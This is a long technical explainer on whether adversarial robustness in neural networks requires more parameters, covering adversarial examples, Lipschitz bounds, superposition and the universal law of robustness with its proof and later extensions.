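# Does adversarial robustness require larger neural networks, and does superposition explain why?

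## What do robustness, capacity and superposition mean?

A neural network that classifies a photograph correctly will often misclassify it after a change too faint for a person to see. Theorems and experiments suggest that a network must be larger to resist such changes than to classify only the original photographs correctly. One possible reason is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A small change to a few features then also changes the others, and separating them requires more dimensions.

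A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them so that the network's outputs match the known labels on a set of examples. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer below, adds a constant called a bias, and usually passes the result through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. An image with d pixel values is a point in a d-dimensional space, and a small change to the image is a short move in that space.

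### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change that would make a network mislabel an image it had classified correctly, and found a barely visible one for every image they tried. Random noise does far less damage. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left about half the images correctly classified, while adversarial changes about one-sixteenth that size reduced accuracy to zero.

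An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, by at most a fixed amount r, so that a model misclassifies it even though its true label is unchanged. The requirement that the true label stay the same limits how large r can sensibly be. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an attacker may change each by more than 0.5, the attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey, and no classifier should be blamed for misclassifying it.

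Researchers measure the budget in two main ways. An ℓ∞ budget caps the change to each pixel separately, while an ℓ2 budget caps the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the summed squared changes. The same r allows a much larger overall change under ℓ∞ than under ℓ2. An image from MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so changing every pixel by 0.3 moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4. Much of the theory uses ℓ2 and many of the experiments use ℓ∞, so a comparison between them can be off by a factor of up to √d.

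Checking every possible change within a budget is impractical for a network of any size, so experimenters rely on attacks that search for a bad one. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) based both testing and training on it. PGD starts at a random point within the budget and computes the gradient of the loss (the training penalty for a wrong answer) with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Under an ℓ∞ budget, it then moves every pixel by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, brings any pixel that exceeds the budget back within it, and repeats. A single step is often enough against an undefended network, and it cut one MNIST classifier's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%.

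Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop, attacking the inputs afresh at each step and adjusting the parameters to fit the attacked versions. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

min over parameters of the average of [ max over changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r of loss(x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input and y is its label. The attacker solves the inner problem, and the trainer solves the outer one. PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so adversarial training gives no guarantee of robustness, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking*.

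Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, against 95.2% for a network trained normally. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under a single-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on true robust accuracy, because a better attack could lower it.

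### The Lipschitz constant

Robust accuracy depends on the test data and the attacker's skill, so theorems usually use a property of the function itself, its Lipschitz constant. This is the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two inputs. If f has Lipschitz constant L, then |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs. Below, "smooth" means having a small Lipschitz constant.

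Suppose a classifier computes a single score and answers "cat" whenever the score is above a threshold. If the score has Lipschitz constant 2, a change of length 0.1 to a photograph can lower its score by at most 0.2. If the photograph's score is 0.5 above the threshold, no change smaller than 0.25 can flip the answer. This safe radius is the margin, 0.5, divided by the Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues describe a family of networks built around this rule. With many classes, the margin is the top score's lead over the runner-up. The proof in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) then also divides by √2, because the two scores can move towards each other at once, so a lead of 0.5 with constant 2 guarantees a radius of about 0.18.

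A small constant with a decent margin rules out adversarial examples, but a large constant does not prove that any exist, since the function may be steep only in some region far from real data. The constant is also hard to find. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a simple upper bound. For AlexNet, an early image classifier, Szegedy and colleagues calculated bounds between 2.75 and 11 for the eight main layers, which multiply to about 790,000. With a constant that large, a margin of 0.5 would guarantee robustness only within a radius of less than a millionth.

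Such figures are usually pessimistic. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes that a network can be much flatter around a given input than its global constant suggests, and that a bound on the local steepness is enough to rule out attacks there. A proof that some network must have a large Lipschitz constant therefore shows only that it is steep somewhere, and a further argument is needed to show that an attacker can exploit that steepness.

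### Fitting the data, and how many parameters it takes

Training error is a model's error on the examples it learned from, and test error is its error on new ones. A model can have zero training error and still do no better than chance on new examples. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) replaced the labels of CIFAR-10 with random ones and trained standard networks on the result. A network with about 1.65 million parameters fitted the random training labels perfectly but had 9.78% accuracy on the test set, where guessing among the ten classes would give about 10%. With the true labels and the same settings, it also fitted the training set perfectly, and its test accuracy was 85.75%.

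Interpolation means fitting the training labels exactly, including their noise. The noise level is the average variance of the label once the input is known, and no predictor can have a lower expected squared error. For example, if labels are +1 or −1 and a tenth of them have been flipped at random, the best prediction for an input whose true label is +1 is 0.8, and the noise level is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The symbol ε stands for how far the training error is below the noise level. A network that interpolates has a training error of zero, so in this example ε is 0.36.

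To interpolate is to fit every training example exactly. Each example is an equation, f(x) = y, and each parameter is an unknown. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) starts from the familiar fact that n equations generally need only n unknowns. For example, a line y = ax + b has two parameters and passes through any two points with different x. Fitting a third point usually takes a curve with three parameters, such as a parabola. Neural networks can come close to this number. Zhang and colleagues constructed a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d parameters that fits any labels on n points in d dimensions. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values each, that is 103,072 parameters. Their trained network had sixteen times as many. Networks in practice are often overparametrized, meaning that they have more parameters than training points,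 and the rule of thumb doesn't explain why they should be.

Robustness might require more parameters than fitting the training data does. Bubeck and Sellke proved that, for a broad class of data, any model that fits below the noise level has a Lipschitz constant of order √(nd/p) or more, where p is its number of parameters. Mądry and colleagues had earlier illustrated the same idea with two groups of points in a plane that a straight line can separate. If every input in a small square around each point must get that point's label, the line may cut through some of the squares, and a boundary that avoids them all may have to bend. This makes it plausible that robustness needs a larger model but doesn't prove it, because a line with enough clearance on both sides also avoids the squares. Giving the right label to every training point and to every input within a set distance of it is called robust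 memorization.

The n-parameter rule holds when the labels can be arbitrary real numbers. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, cite a proof that ReLU networks then need a number of parameters proportional to n. Deep networks can use far fewer when the points keep a minimum distance from one another and the labels come from a short list. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, built networks that memorize n such points with about √n parameters, up to logarithmic factors. However, these parameters must be very precise. A million yes-or-no labels contain up to a million bits, so a thousand parameters must hold about a thousand bits each, whereas ordinary software stores 32 or fewer per parameter. Vardi and colleagues proved that such high-precision weights are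 unavoidable whenever the number of parameters grows more slowly than n.

### What "capacity" measures

Capacity is how much a model can represent, and researchers use the word for several quantities. The results above use the parameter count p. Another is width, the number of neurons in a layer, usually the widest one. In a two-layer network with k neurons, parameter count rises with width because each neuron has d incoming weights, a bias and one outgoing weight. Including a final bias, p = k(d + 2) + 1, which gives 78,601 parameters for a network with 100 neurons and an MNIST digit as input.

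In a network with two hidden layers of the same width k, the number of parameters is no longer proportional to the width. There are k × k weights between the hidden layers, so doubling the width quadruples the number of these weights. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers*, showed that such a network can memorize most datasets of n points with about √n hidden neurons, which still means a number of parameters of order n. Experiments on robustness mostly vary width. For example, Mądry and colleagues enlarged their CIFAR-10 network by making its layers ten times wider.

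The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a model is the largest number of points, placed as favourably as possible, to which the model can give every combination of two labels by changing its parameters. A straight line in the plane can do this for three points but never for four, so its VC dimension is 3. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that the largest attainable VC dimension of ReLU networks grows roughly as the number of parameters times the number of layers, with an extra logarithmic factor. A deeper network can therefore have a larger VC dimension than a shallower one with the same number of parameters. A high VC dimension requires only one favourable placement of the points, whereas a memorization theorem requires the network to fit the labels for every allowed placement. Yang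 and Yang use this difference to explain why VC arguments give weak lower bounds.

### Features, superposition and interference

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve in an image or the grammatical number of a noun. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats features as directions in the space of a layer's activations, the values its neurons take for a given input. The classic evidence comes from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". A layer with m dimensions can hold only m perpendicular directions. Superposition occurs when the layer represents F features and F is larger than m, so some of their directions must overlap. The ratio F/m, the number of features per dimension, measures how heavily a layer uses superposition.

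Overlap has a cost. To read a feature's strength, the next layer projects the activation onto that feature's direction. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the result for directions of length 1 as

readout of feature j = a_j + Σ a_i (v_j · v_i), summed over all i other than j

where a_i is the strength of feature i and v_i its direction. The first term is the true signal. The sum is interference, the false signal that other features add because their directions overlap with that of feature j.

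A simple example has three features in a plane, represented by the unit vectors (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2). The vectors are 120 degrees apart, and the dot product of any two is −1/2. Activating only the first feature, at strength 1, gives a readout of 1 for that feature and −1/2 for each of the others. If a ReLU follows, it sets the two negative values to zero and removes the interference. But if two features are active at strength 1, each has a readout of 1/2 instead of 1, and the ReLU does not correct this error.

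| Features active at strength 1 | Readouts of features 1, 2 and 3 | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Two active features each lose half their strength. Three cancel out, and the layer's state is the same as if none were present.

How well this works depends on how often features occur together. Features are sparse when each is absent from most inputs. If each of the three is present on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together on about 0.7% of inputs, and the plane represents the other 99.3% without error. If each is present half the time, two or more occur together on half of all inputs. The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained on artificial data showed the same dependence on sparsity. When features were dense, the networks gave perpendicular directions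 to the most important ones and dropped the rest. As features became sparser, the networks represented more of them. Five equal features in a plane, for example, formed a regular pentagon. Neighbours there are 72 degrees apart and interfere positively, by about 0.31, which a ReLU alone does not remove. The trained networks compensated with a slightly negative bias, which cuts off small false signals, and with somewhat longer vectors.

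"Capacity" has another meaning in this literature. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) defines a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension that the feature has to itself. This is the square of the feature's dot product with itself, divided by the sum of its squared dot products with all the features, including itself. Each vector in the triangle has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3, and the three capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions available.

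Sparsity protects a network only on ordinary inputs, and an attacker can choose an input that activates features in combinations natural data never produces. Networks commonly have to represent more features than they have dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues point out that ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, distinguishes 1,000 classes using 512 dimensions, and that the language model Llama 3 8B uses 4,096 dimensions for a vocabulary of more than 128,000 entries, or over 31 entries per dimension. Classes and vocabulary entries are easy to count, but there is no agreed list of the features in a network's middle layers, or even an agreed definition of a feature, so any value of F for those layers is an estimate.

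## What does the universal law of robustness say, and how is it proved?

The law began as a conjecture in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj, 2020). They took n random points on the unit sphere in d dimensions and labelled each +1 or −1 by coin flip. They conjectured that, with high probability, every two-layer network with k neurons that fits such data has a Lipschitz constant of at least c√(n/k), where c is a fixed positive number.

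A network needs only about n/d neurons to fit the labels, because each neuron has d weights. At that size, the conjectured Lipschitz constant is about √d. Reducing it to order 1 takes about n neurons, one for each training point. A robust network would therefore need about d times as many neurons as one that only fits the labels.

One neuron per point is enough. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are nearly perpendicular, so the inputs x with x_i · x ≥ 0.9 form a cap around x_i that contains no other training point, and no two caps overlap. The neuron 10 · ReLU(x_i · x − 0.9) is zero outside its cap and equals 1 at x_i. Adding up n such neurons, each multiplied by its point's label, fits all the data with a Lipschitz constant of 10. With only k < n neurons, each has to fit several points. Bubeck and colleagues built such networks with a Lipschitz constant of about n/k, up to a logarithmic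 factor. Ignoring that factor, the constant is about 10 at one neuron per ten points, while the conjectured lower bound is about 3.2.

It was harder to prove that no network can do better. They proved this when n is about d. A network with k neurons responds to its input only along k directions. Two oppositely labelled points are about √2 apart, but on average only a fraction k/d of the squared distance lies along those directions. The output has to change by 2 over that shorter distance, so the Lipschitz constant is at least of order √(d/k). They also proved a version for polynomial activations, when n is about d raised to the polynomial's degree. For general activations, and networks without biases, they could show only that an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, the length of the output weight vector times the most that the first layer can stretch an input, is at least √(n/k). The true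 constant could be far smaller than this upper bound.

Their experiments agreed with the conjecture. They trained ReLU networks on 10,000 random points, varied d from 10 to 5,000, and recorded the steepest slope among 1,000 random inputs. This slope stayed roughly constant when k = n and grew in proportion to √d when k = 10n/d. Sampling can miss the steepest places, so these figures are lower bounds on the true maximum slope.

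*A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (2021) extended the idea to deeper networks with limited weights. Its lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is inversely proportional to Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can match random labels. Bubeck and Sellke then found an argument that works for almost any class of functions.

### The theorem and its assumptions

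A two-layer network with k neurons has about kd parameters, so √(n/k) is about √(nd/p). Bubeck and Sellke proved a bound of this second form, which makes no mention of neurons. They assumed the following:

- The n training pairs (x_i, y_i) are independent draws from one distribution, with labels between −1 and 1.
- The p parameters control the function smoothly. Moving the parameter vector by a distance η changes the output by at most Jη at every input.
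- The weights are bounded, so that all allowed parameter vectors lie in a region of diameter W.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of distributions that do.
- The labels are noisy, with a noise level σ² greater than zero.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the data, every function in the class whose training error is σ² − ε or less has a Lipschitz constant L that satisfies

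L ≥ (ε / σ) · √( nd / (C c [p log(1 + 60WJ/ε) + log(4/δ)]) )

where C is a fixed number and c comes from the isoperimetry condition. Because J and W appear only inside a logarithm, they can be as large as any fixed power of n and d without changing the bound much. In a deep network J grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the logarithm grows in proportion to depth. The theorem also requires d to be at least a constant multiple of cL²σ²/ε².

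The factor ε/σ measures how much noise the function has fitted. In the earlier example with a tenth of the labels flipped, ε and σ² are both 0.36 for a function that interpolates, so ε/σ = 0.6. The conference version of Bubeck and Sellke uses ε instead, or 0.36 here, but does not need the condition on d. With coin-flip labels, the noise level is 1, and both factors are 1 for a perfect fit. If training stops when the error reaches the noise level, ε is zero and the theorem gives no bound.

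Isoperimetry is the least familiar of these conditions. A distribution satisfies it with constant c if, for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L and every t ≥ 0,

P( |f(x) − average of f| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp( −d t² / (2cL²) )

For example, the first coordinate of a point on the unit sphere is a function with Lipschitz constant 1. It ranges from −1 to 1, but in 784 dimensions its standard deviation is 1/√784, or about 0.036, so it is close to zero on nearly all of the sphere. Isoperimetry requires every smooth function to be nearly constant in this way. Gaussian data of typical length 1 satisfy it with c = 1, and uniform distributions on spheres and on cubes of diameter 1 satisfy it with c of order 1. It also holds on some curved surfaces, with the dimension of the surface in place of d.

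Real data usually come in clusters, and a smooth function can average +1 on pictures of cats and −1 on pictures of dogs. The theorem allows for this by letting the data be a mixture of q components that each satisfy isoperimetry, provided that 10⁴ · q log(8q/δ) is at most nε². Each component then contains enough training points for its noise to average out.

### The proof

Each label is y_i = g(x_i) + z_i, where g(x) is the average label for input x and z_i is the noise. The proof has three steps. First, a function that fits the labels too well must match the noise. Second, a smooth function chosen before seeing the data almost never matches the noise. Third, a class with few parameters contains so few distinct functions that probably no smooth function in it matches the noise.

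#### Fitting below the noise level means matching the noise

Let h = f − g be the difference between the fitted function and the average label. The squared error at point i is (h(x_i) − z_i)². Expanding the square and averaging over the training set gives

2 · average of z_i h(x_i) = average of h(x_i)² + average of z_i² − training error

The average of z_i h(x_i) is at least about ε/2, because the training error is at most σ² − ε, the average of z_i² is close to σ², and the average of h(x_i)² cannot be negative. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) includes a lemma that makes this exact for any dataset. If the average of z_i² is at least σ² − ε/4, then the average of z_i h(x_i) is at least 3ε/8.

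The function g doesn't depend on which training points were drawn, so its correlation with their noise is close to zero. f must therefore account for the correlation, and Bubeck and Sellke show that the average of z_i f(x_i) is at least ε/4 with high probability. With coin-flip labels, g is zero and the whole label is noise, so a function that fits the labels perfectly has a correlation of 1 with the noise.

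#### A fixed smooth function almost never matches the noise

Let f be a single function fixed before the data are drawn, and let each label be +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the average of f is zero or higher, then to fit the data f must equal −1 at each of the roughly n/2 points labelled −1, which is at least 1 below its average. Isoperimetry limits the probability of this at any one point to 2 exp(−d/(2cL²)), which is about 10⁻¹⁷⁰ for d = 784 and c = L = 1. The points are independent, so these probabilities multiply, and the probability of fitting all of them is of order exp(−nd/L²), leaving out constants. If the average of f is negative, the same argument applies to the points labelled +1.

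A steeper function has a better chance. With L = 28, the formula for one point gives a number above 1, so it doesn't rule anything out.

For an approximate fit and general labels, Bubeck and Sellke split f(x_i) into the average of f and a deviation from it. The average contributes little to the correlation, because the noise itself averages out over n points. The deviations have a typical size of L√(c/d), by isoperimetry, and multiplying them by the noise gives independent quantities with mean zero. The average of n such quantities is typically about L√(c/(nd)). The probability that it reaches ε/8 is at most

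2 exp( −ε² nd / (10⁴ c L²) )

The dimension d enters the law at this step. Without isoperimetry, the deviations could be as large as 1, and Hoeffding's inequality, the standard bound for averages of independent bounded quantities, would give a probability of the form exp(−constant · nε²), which does not improve as d grows. According to *The Price of Robustness* (2026), isoperimetry gives the stronger bound only when L is below √(d/c).

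The same calculation works for mixtures if we measure each point's deviation from the average of f over its own component. The version with ε/σ comes from treating the noise more carefully. The proof above uses only the bound |z_i| ≤ 2, but |z_i| is typically about σ, which may be much smaller.

#### A finite class contains few chances to succeed

Suppose the class contains N functions, none with a Lipschitz constant above L. The probability that at least one of them fits is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, which is about

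N · exp(−nd/L²) = exp( log N − nd/L² )

This is tiny when L is well below √(nd/log N). So with high probability, any function in the class that fits the data has a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(nd/log N). This holds even if f is chosen after seeing the data, because the sum covers every function in the class.

#### Rounding the parameters makes the class finite

A class with p real parameters contains infinitely many functions, but most of them are nearly identical to others. Bubeck and Sellke therefore select a finite set of parameter vectors, called a net, such that every vector they need to consider is within ε/(8J) of a member. Replacing a vector with the nearest member changes the function's output by at most ε/8 at every input, and its training error by at most ε/2. If a function's training error is ε below the noise level, its replacement's error is at least ε/2 below it.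 The net contains only functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most L, so the replacement is smooth too.

The net needs at most (1 + 60WJ/ε)^p members. The logarithm of its size N is then at most p log(1 + 60WJ/ε), which is p up to a logarithmic factor. For example, rounding each parameter to one of 1,000 values leaves 1000^p functions, so log N is about 6.9p. Replacing log N with p in the finite bound gives √(nd/p).

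Using fewer but more precise weights does not necessarily make the class smaller. Each parameter stored to b bits adds about b to log N, up to a constant factor, so log N is still of order n for the high-precision memorizing networks of Vardi and colleagues.

Peter proves that fitting below the noise level requires p to be at least of order nε², up to logarithms, even when the functions in the class can be arbitrarily steep. For a fixed ε, the law is therefore informative for p between about n, where such fits become possible, and nd, where the bound on L falls to order 1.

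### A numerical example

The MNIST training set has n = 60,000 images of dimension d = 784, so nd is about 47 million. The table gives √(nd/p) for several values of p, dropping constants and logarithms and setting ε/σ to 1. The middle column gives the width of a two-layer network with p parameters.

| Parameters p | Width of a two-layer network | √(nd/p) |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 76 | 28 |
| 600,000 | 763 | 8.9 |
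| 5,880,000 | 7,481 | 2.8 |
| 47,040,000 | 59,847 | 1 |

A model with as many parameters as training points must have a Lipschitz constant of order 28. A constant of order 1 takes about 47 million parameters, and halving the constant takes four times as many parameters. With labels of ±1 and a decision threshold at zero, a model that fits the data perfectly has a margin of 1 at each training point, so a Lipschitz constant of 28 guarantees robustness only within a radius of 0.036 around each point.

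The dropped constants are large. Peter gives a complete version of the bound:

L ≥ (ε/512) · √( nd / (cQ) ), with Q = p log(48WJ/ε) + log(16/δ)

In the most favourable case, W = J = 1, the proven bound is about 0.028 for Gaussian inputs, coin-flip labels, a perfect fit and p = n = 60,000. This is a thousandth of the 28 in the table, and weaker than the bound from a simple distance argument. Two random inputs of length 1 are about √2 apart, so a function that equals +1 at one and −1 at the other has a Lipschitz constant of at least about 1.4. Even with W = J = 1, d would have to be about a million before the proven bound for p = n rose above 1.

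The condition on mixtures is similarly demanding. With one component for each of the ten digits, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about 740,000 training images. Peter did not try to find the best constants, so the number needed may be much smaller. The theorem establishes how the necessary Lipschitz constant scales with n, d and p, and the numbers in the table are estimates based on that scaling. Using 784 for d is also doubtful, and Bubeck and Sellke use a much smaller effective dimension when they compare the law with experiments on MNIST and ImageNet.

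### Functions that come close to the bound

A lower bound could be far too pessimistic in the other direction, if every function that fits the data were in fact much steeper than √(nd/p). Bubeck and Sellke rule this out with an explicit construction. They place a bump on every training point:

f(x) = Σ y_i · bump(‖x − x_i‖), summed over the n training points

The bump equals 1 at distance zero and falls smoothly to zero by distance 1. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost certainly more than 1 apart, as long as n is at most a fixed power of d. Each bump is then zero at all the other training points, so f fits every label. If the bumps instead reach zero by distance 1/2, they do not overlap, and a slope of about 2 is enough to fit the labels.

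Specifying this function requires storing d coordinates and one label for each training point, for a total of n(d + 1) parameters. In the example, that is 47.1 million, almost exactly the number in the last row of the table. The law therefore scales correctly at the robust end, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

For smaller p, they first project all inputs onto a fixed subspace with p/n dimensions. The subspace doesn't depend on the data, so it needs no parameters of its own, and each training point now takes only p/n coordinates. But projection shrinks the distances between points by a factor of about √(nd/p), so the bumps must be narrower and steeper by the same factor. For example, projecting from 784 dimensions to 98 cuts the number of parameters to 5.88 million (plus the labels), but it also cuts distances to about 35% of what they were and makes the slope 2.8 times as steep, as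 in the third row of the table. The subspace needs at least about log n dimensions, since otherwise some points would land too close together.

These functions are lookup tables. They are smooth and fit the training labels, but return zero for an input far from all the training points. Their existence proves that p = n(d + 1) parameters are enough to fit noisy labels smoothly, but doesn't establish how many a network needs to also classify new images well.

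They are not two-layer networks either, so they do not settle the converse that Bubeck and colleagues conjectured. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, built a ReLU network with 2n neurons that fits any labels between −1 and 1 with a Lipschitz constant below 5, provided that the data points lie on the sphere and the dot product of every two points is at most 1/8 in absolute value. Random points satisfy this once d is a large enough multiple of log n. It remains unknown whether two-layer networks can attain √(n/k) when k is much smaller than n.

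Training experiments have not settled the matter. Shmalo trained ReLU networks on 192 random points in 24 dimensions, with a penalty that favoured smooth solutions, until their mean squared error was well below the noise level of 1. The measured Lipschitz constant fell by only 14%, from 5.5 with 24 neurons to 4.8 with 384, while √(n/k) fell from 2.8 to 0.7. Smoother networks may exist at the larger widths, because the penalty acts on an upper bound for the Lipschitz constant and the training did not reach the true minimum. Still, a lower bound that falls with size does not guarantee that larger networks trained in practice will be smoother.

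### Why the weights must be bounded

The net is finite only if the parameters lie in a bounded region. Without that restriction, the number of parameters would do little to limit which functions the model can approximate, since a single real number can encode unlimited information. For example, one parameter could pick an entry from a list of smooth functions that together approximate every smooth function.

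Bubeck and Sellke turn this idea into a three-layer network. They divide the sphere into 2^d cells according to the signs of the coordinates, leaving out thin strips along the borders. If there are at most 2^d/100 training points, most are alone in their cells. A function that equals +1 or −1 on each cell and changes gradually across the strips can give each of these points its correct label. A single parameter with values up to 2^(2^d) selects one of the 2^(2^d) such functions. With high probability, some value of this parameter gives a function that fits at least three quarters of the points exactly.

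The Lipschitz constant of the selected function is of order d^(3/2). In 30 dimensions it is about 160, and the construction can handle 10.7 million points. Without the logarithm, the bound √(nd/p) with p = 1 would be about 18,000. The parameter affects the output smoothly, and the inputs are uniform on a sphere, so only the parameter's size breaks the theorem's conditions. Its logarithm is about 2^d, which makes the true bound negligible. But the network uses a strange activation function for which Bubeck and Sellke have no explicit formula, and they left open whether ReLU networks allow a similar construction.

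The universal law did not prove the original conjecture, which had no limit on the weights. Shmalo has now proved it, up to a logarithmic factor, for two-layer networks with ReLU or any other continuous piecewise-linear activation. In these networks, the Lipschitz constant itself limits the weights that matter. The output of a ReLU network has a crease wherever a neuron switches on, and the slope jumps there by an amount proportional to the neuron's weights. If the function has Lipschitz constant L, its slope in any direction stays between −L and L, so no jump can exceed 2L. Two neurons with large opposite weights can cancel if their creases coincide, but merging them into one neuron leaves the function unchanged. If their creases differ, one crease has points where the other neuron doesn't affect the jump, so the limit applies. Once all neurons with coinciding creases are merged, the remaining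 weights are bounded and a finite net exists.

This argument depends on creases in the activation function. With a smooth activation, two nearly identical neurons can have huge weights of opposite sign and still sum to a function with a small Lipschitz constant, so a small Lipschitz constant doesn't limit the size of the weights. For general activations, the conjecture remains open at most widths. Shmalo proves it for a single neuron with any Lipschitz activation, given enough data, without losing a logarithmic factor.

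### Sparse networks and distillation

Many weights in a large network can be set to zero after training with little effect on its accuracy, a process called pruning. A pruned network has fewer parameters, and Bubeck and Sellke show that the law then applies to the number that remain. If at most s of the p weights are non-zero, there are at most p^s ways to choose their positions. For each choice, the net for the values needs (1 + 60WJ/ε)^s members. The logarithm of the total is

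s log( p(1 + 60WJ/ε) )

which replaces p log(1 + 60WJ/ε) in the theorem. The full number of weights now appears only inside the logarithm. Pruning a network from 47 million weights to one million would raise the bound in the example from 1 to about 6.9, before constants and logarithms.

This count allows for every possible pattern of zeros, as if the pattern could depend on the data in any way. *No Free Prune* (Kumar, Luo and Sellke, 2024) replaces it with an effective parameter count, which is the number of non-zero weights plus the mutual information between the pattern and the training data, a measure in bits of how much the pattern reveals about the data. A pattern fixed before training reveals nothing, so only the non-zero weights count. A pattern learned from the data acts like extra yes-or-no parameters. If 5% of 47 million weights are non-zero, about 2.4 million remain, but their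 positions can hold up to 13.5 million bits. Two equally sparse networks can therefore have different lower bounds on their Lipschitz constants, depending on how their non-zero weights were chosen.

Distillation is another way to obtain a small network from a large one, by training the small network to imitate the outputs of the trained large one. The theorem still limits how smooth the small network's fit can be, because it applies to every function in a class, however training arrived at it. If the small network has s parameters and a fixed design, its Lipschitz constant must be of order √(nd/s), regardless of how good the large network is.

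The remaining way around the law is to let the large network determine the design of the small one, for instance by choosing which of its own weights to keep. The sparse version of the law covers this case. A large network with 1,000 times as many weights adds log 1000, or 6.9, to the logarithm in the bound. If the logarithm was 20 before, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant falls by about 14%. Bubeck and Sellke point out that avoiding the law this way would require starting from an exponentially large network.

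## Does the law survive when its assumptions are changed?

Researchers have since relaxed most of the theorem's conditions. The bound √(nd/p) also holds for other losses and, in a modified form, for classifiers. If the inputs can have any distribution, the bound loses the factor d. It doesn't apply to a network that doesn't fit the label noise.

### Inputs from any distribution

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, replaced isoperimetry with an inequality that holds for all inputs in a region of limited diameter. For a function with Lipschitz constant L,

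P( |f(x) − average of f| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp( −t² / (2L² · diameter²) )

Isoperimetry has an extra d in the exponent, and this is where the law loses it. The rest of the proof goes through as before. For inputs in a ball of radius 1, every function that fits below the noise level then satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

L ≥ (ε/32) · √( n / (p ln(36WJ/ε) + ln(2/δ)) )

This bound is √(n/p) instead of √(nd/p), up to constants and logarithms. It holds for distances in any norm, including ℓ∞, whereas Bubeck and Sellke's theorem is for ℓ2. To recover the factor d, the data would have to fit in a region of diameter about 1/√d, which is 0.036 for images the size of MNIST's.

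The Poincaré inequality, an intermediate condition, limits the variance of a smooth function but allows larger deviations than isoperimetry does. Bubeck and Sellke state, without writing out the proof, that this condition gives a bound of n√d/p. The table compares the three conditions for MNIST's n and d, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Condition on the inputs | Chance of a deviation of 1 at one input | Lower bound on L | p at which the bound falls to 1 |
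|---|---|---|---|
| Isoperimetry | exp(−d/L²) | √(nd/p) | nd = 47 million |
| Poincaré inequality | exp(−√d/L) | n√d/p | n√d = 1.7 million |
| Limited diameter only | exp(−1/L²) | √(n/p) | n = 60,000 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that on the order of n parameters may be enough for a robust fit. A weaker lower bound doesn't prove this, because it has to hold even for the least demanding distribution. Isoperimetric data still require about nd parameters. But if all inputs lie in a known subspace of order log n dimensions, about n log n parameters are enough, because Bubeck and Sellke's lookup table has to store only the coordinates in that subspace.

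The bound for arbitrary distributions is also nearly trivial. By Hoeffding's inequality and the same count of functions, any fit below the noise level needs at least about nε² parameters, up to logarithms. With that many parameters, ε√(n/p) is at most about 1, so the bound never requires a Lipschitz constant L above order 1. Fitting two oppositely labelled points already requires that much, since points in the unit ball are at most 2 apart. *The Price of Robustness* traces the problem to inequalities based on diameter. Once L exceeds 2 divided by the diameter, they are no stronger than Hoeffding's inequality, which does not depend on L.

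Wu and colleagues present their result as a proof of the two-layer conjecture for networks with limited weights. However, the conjectured bound is √(n/k), where k is the number of neurons, and their bound replaces k with the number of parameters. A two-layer network has about kd parameters, so their bound is weaker by a factor of √d.

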